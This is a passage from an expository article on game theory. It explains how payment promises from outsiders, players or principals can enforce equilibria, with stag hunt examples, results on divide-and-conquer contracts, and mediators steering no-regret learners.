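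The outsider must have the money even if it expects to keep it. In the stag hunt 8 points are enough, because at most one hunter can be waiting alone. The outsider will also have to pay when one hunter goes for hares by mistake and leaves the other waiting. If each hunter makes this mistake 1 per cent of the time, the payments average about 0.16 points per hunt.

If a promise is too large, the players can defraud the outsider by conspiring to collect it. If the outsider promised a lone stag hunter 12, the hunters could arrange for one of them to hunt hares, collect 20 between them and split it, which beats the 18 they get from hunting the stag together. The promise should therefore be between 7 and 10. The promises of 10 in the server example are too large, because two users who both chose the fast server would collect 16 between them instead of 10. Promises of just over 1 to the first user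 and just over 4 to the second would work as well and leave the users nothing to gain by conspiring.

The outsider also has to observe what each player did. In Brandts and Cooper's experiment, the managers' bonus depended only on the lowest effort in the firm, so everyone choosing 0 remained an equilibrium whatever the bonus rate. A manager who could see each employee's effort could promise to refund slightly more than 5 points for every unit by which that employee exceeded the lowest effort. Choosing 40 would then be a dominant strategy even at the lowest bonus rate, and if all four employees chose 40, the manager would refund nothing.

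### A promise from one of the players

In 2010, Ashton Anderson, Yoav Shoham and Alon Altman studied what they called internal implementation, in which one of the players makes the binding promises.

Suppose Artemis promises to pay Calliope 8 if Calliope hunts the stag and Artemis doesn't. Hunting the stag is now dominant for Calliope, so Artemis expects her to do it. Artemis then gets 9 from joining her and 8 − 8 = 0 from hunting hares, so both hunt the stag and Artemis pays nothing.

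This promise also answers Aumann's objection that Artemis wants Calliope to hunt the stag even when Artemis means to hunt hares. With 8 at stake, an Artemis who meant to hunt hares would get 0 if Calliope hunted the stag and 7 if she didn't, so she would not want Calliope to believe her.

In any two-player game, a player can use such promises to make the other's part in an equilibrium dominant. Her own part remains a best reply, because the payments only make it more expensive for her to depart from it. But she may prefer to pay for an outcome other than the equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, one partner can offer the other 1.01 for high effort, whatever she does herself. The other accepts, works hard and gets 6.01, while she chooses low effort and gets 8 − 1.01 = 6.99. Both do better than the 6 they would each have had, and she does better than if she had also worked hard and paid.

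### Accepting any of several outcomes

An outsider can easily compute the price of a single outcome, but the problem is harder if it would accept any of several outcomes, because it must then also decide which strategies to leave the players.

A set of outcomes can cost less to enforce than any single outcome in it. In matching pennies, each outcome has a positive price because the loser always wants to switch, but an outsider who is happy with all four pays nothing. A set is free if every unwanted strategy has a wanted one that does at least as well whenever the others play wanted strategies. The outsider can cover the remaining cases with promises that never fall due. A Nash equilibrium is a free set with a single outcome.

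Chen, Haydn and colleagues (2022) prove in *Game Implementation* that finding out whether promises can keep players within a given set is NP-hard, even with two players and a budget of zero. Monderer and Tennenholtz had claimed that the general problem was hard, but their proof contained an error. The hard part is choosing, for each unwanted strategy, the wanted strategy that should dominate it, because each player's right choice depends on which strategies the other has left. With many players, the problem stays hard even if each has only two strategies and is affected by only three other players.

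### Paying players only for their own choices

Contracts often can't make one person's pay depend on what someone else does. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, studies a principal who contracts separately with several agents whose choices affect each other. He asks what happens if the principal can't choose which equilibrium the agents play, or can't offer them different contracts.

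In the stag hunt, such a principal can pay Calliope for hunting the stag whatever Artemis does. Just over 7 is enough to make Stag her better choice even if she hunts alone. Artemis, who knows about the offer, can then be sure that Calliope will hunt the stag, and joins her without being paid. But this time the principal actually pays the 7, although the hunters' total rises by only 4. If it had to make both hunters the same offer, it would pay twice as much, because (Hare, Hare) remains an equilibrium unless each is offered more than 7.

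Halac (2024), in *Contracting for Coordination*, describes the general solution when agents are keener to act the more others do:

1. The principal ranks the agents.
2. It pays each one just enough to make acting worthwhile if only the agents ranked earlier act.
3. A tiny extra payment to each then leaves everyone acting as the only equilibrium.

The first agent is paid enough to act whatever the others do, the second enough to act if the first does, and so on. No cheaper scheme guarantees that everyone acts. In Halac's example, acting costs each of two agents 1 if both act and 2 if only one does. Paying each of them 1 makes joint action an equilibrium, but the principal must pay one agent 2 and the other 1 to rule out the equilibrium in which neither acts. Identical agents are therefore paid differently, and the choice of who gets more is arbitrary. The problem does not arise when agents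 are less willing to act when more others do, because the cheapest payments that make joint action an equilibrium then already guarantee it.

Guaranteeing the outcome this way can be expensive. Suppose ten hunters must all turn up to catch a stag worth 9 to each, and each can always get 7 by hunting hares instead. The principal has to pay nine of them just over 7 each, or just over 63 in total, for a combined gain of 20.

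When agents differ, the total payment depends on the order in which the leader reassures them. In another example from Halac, a firm needs 3 units of capital, its chance of success is one third for each unit invested, and investors can get 10 per cent elsewhere. An investor who puts in one unit and expects no one else to invest must receive 30 per cent on success to match the safe return. The required rate falls to 15 per cent with two units invested and 10 per cent with all three. If one investor has 2 units and the other has 1, the firm pays 0.4 in total when it reassures the larger investor first and 0.5 when it starts with the smaller. The larger investor therefore gets the higher rate of return.

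Eyal Winter's *Incentives and Discrimination* (2004) extends the argument to employers who can't see effort and can only pay a bonus when the project succeeds. In a simple example, two employees each have a task, and the project succeeds only if both tasks do. A task always succeeds if the employee works and succeeds half the time if the employee shirks. Effort costs 1. If one employee works, the other's effort raises the project's chance of success from 1/2 to 1, so a bonus of 2 is enough. If one shirks, the other's effort raises the chance only from 1/4 to 1/2, so the bonus must be 4. To be sure that both work, the employer must offer one of them just over 4 and the other just over 2.

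These schemes protect the principal against the worst equilibrium. A less cautious principal can pay less and treat people alike. If the hunters play the risk-dominant equilibrium, a total of just over 6 is enough to make them hunt the stag, and the principal can split it equally. In *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, Chan finds that for a large class of games, ranking is the best scheme under every selection rule more pessimistic than potential maximisation, which selects the risk-dominant equilibrium in the stag hunt.

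Ranking also depends on what the agents know about each other's contracts. Artemis goes for the stag unpaid only because she knows what the principal offered Calliope. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that such offers can arise in equilibrium when they are public, but not when they are private and an agent who receives an unexpected offer assumes that the others' offers haven't changed.

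Unequal pay is avoidable. Segal's *Contracting with Externalities* (1999) shows that a principal who can make each agent's trade depend on messages from the others can reach an efficient outcome by threatening anyone who deviates. Yuan's *Costless Coordination through Public Contracting* (2025) finds public bonuses that secure full effort from a team at the lowest possible cost, without discrimination. Yuan requires only that full effort survive repeated removal of dominated strategies, so the result, like Monderer and Tennenholtz's theorem, relies on players avoiding such strategies.

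### Steering players who learn by trial

The players considered so far work out the effect of a promise before acting. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) ask whether promises also work on players who repeat a game many times and adjust their play to what has worked.

A player's regret is how much better they would have done by using the best single strategy in every round. A no-regret learner's regret per round shrinks towards zero. Many simple learning rules achieve this, typically with total regret that grows like the square root of the number of rounds, T. Such learners can easily end up in a bad equilibrium. In a simulated stag hunt by Zhang and Farina's group, only one of four starting points led to the better equilibrium.

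A mediator now watches the players and pays them after each round. It succeeds if the average payment per round and the share of rounds in which play departs from the target both shrink towards zero as the game goes on.

In Aumann's stag hunt, the promise of 8 is enough because it makes Stag beat Hare by exactly 1, whatever the other hunter does. A hunter's regret is therefore at least the number of times they have hunted hares. Suppose neither hunter's regret exceeds 10√T after T rounds. Over a million rounds, each hunts hares at most 10,000 times. The mediator pays 8 only when exactly one hunter hunts hares, which happens at most 20,000 times, so the average payment is at most 0.16 per round. Over 100 million rounds, it is at most 0.016 per round.

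The total still grows, and Zhang and colleagues show that it must. Suppose the mediator has a fixed budget, however large. The hunters could hunt hares in every round where (Hare, Hare) is still an equilibrium. A promise that breaks this equilibrium must offer at least one hunter more than 7 for hunting the stag alone, so that hunter hunts the stag and collects. The budget can cover only a limited number of these payments. In all other rounds the hunters play best replies, so their total regret stays bounded even though they hunt hares nearly all the time.

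For targets that aren't strict equilibria, the mediator adds a small bonus. Measure payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1. In each round, a player who keeps to the target receives α, and a further 1 if anyone else departs from it. The extra 1 covers the most that the others' departure could cost the player, so keeping to the target is always better by at least α. The algorithm then has to balance two costs:

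- A player whose average regret is r departs from the target in at most a share r/α of rounds, so a larger bonus means fewer departures.
- With two players, the average payment to each is at most α + r/α, so a larger bonus also costs more once they comply.

The best compromise is to set α near √r. If regret is √T over 100 million rounds, then r is 0.0001 and α is 0.01. Players depart from the target at most 1 per cent of the time, and each receives at most 0.02 per round on average. Both bounds shrink in proportion to T^(−1/4), so reducing them tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

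Games with several moves are harder to steer if the mediator sees only the moves that players actually make. Zhang and colleagues describe a stag hunt in which hunters choose in turn and the hunt ends as soon as someone goes for hares. The mediator rarely sees anyone choose the stag while the others are hunting hares, so it has few chances to reward that choice without also paying in the good equilibrium. With many hunters, the reward must be very large because it is so rarely paid. No fixed cap on payments per round therefore works for every game. If the cap can grow with the number of rounds T, steering is possible, though average payments shrink more slowly, in proportion to T^(−1/8).

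For some targets, the mediator must give advice as well as promise payments. Suppose the mediator wants two players to reach the mixed equilibrium of a game in which each wants to match the other. Payments alone can't hold them there cheaply, because the players may settle on matching each other instead. If the mediator privately recommends a move to each player, following the recommendation becomes a pure equilibrium of a larger game, and the same payments can steer the players to it. Zhang and colleagues tested the method with standard learning algorithms on small games, some of them poker-like. In most of the games, the players reached the target exactly with promises of at most 8 times the payoff range.

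### Steering without knowing the payoffs

So far the mediator has known what the players want, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* that it can find out by paying them. The mediator cannot simply raise the payment for an action until the player takes it, because learners are still influenced by payments from earlier rounds and may take a long time to respond. Instead, it treats the problem as a contest in which the player tries to earn as much as possible and the mediator adjusts payments to keep those earnings low. The contest settles when the payments exactly cancel the player's preferences. If a player likes one action 0.3 more than another, the average payment for the less attractive one ends up 0.3 higher. The mediator needs to learn only these differences, because only they affect behaviour.

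A mediator may also do best by paying forever. If the two partners' high effort is worth more than 2 to the mediator each round, it gains by continuing to pay them 1 each. Zhang and Chen's group identify the best average result a mediator can achieve when it counts payments as a cost. With enough rounds, a mediator that doesn't know the payoffs at first can get as close to that result as it likes, and one that knows them from the start can't do better in the long run.

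Two other papers show when steering gets harder. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) is about a leader who influences a learner only through its own moves, without payments. Without further information about the learner, the leader may be unable to discover what the learner wants. In *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025), the mediator combines payments with control over what players learn about an uncertain situation, and steering in every such game requires payments that don't shrink over time.

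Zhang and Farina's group had left open whether a mediator that sees only the players' moves could find the best equilibrium while steering them towards it. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, show that it can, even when it doesn't know the payoffs. Their mediator uses some rounds to test pairs of payment levels, which narrows down each payoff difference, and steers with its current estimates in the rest. Over 100 million rounds, about a million are tests. The proof assumes that players learn separately in each context the mediator announces, so tests don't affect how they respond to steering.

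They also ran the method 20 times on a stag hunt where two stag hunters get 1 each and two hare hunters get 0.6 each. The players began following the mediator's advice almost at once, but the advice took longer to settle on the stag because the mediator was still learning which equilibrium was best.

The promised payments can be very large. With two players and 100 million rounds, the mediator pays each player 0.1 per round when both follow its advice, but if only one does, it owes that player 160 times the game's payoff range. Two players who took turns disobeying would each collect an average of 80 per round. The guarantee of small payments doesn't cover them because it assumes no-regret learners, and each of them would have earned slightly more by always following the advice while the other kept alternating.
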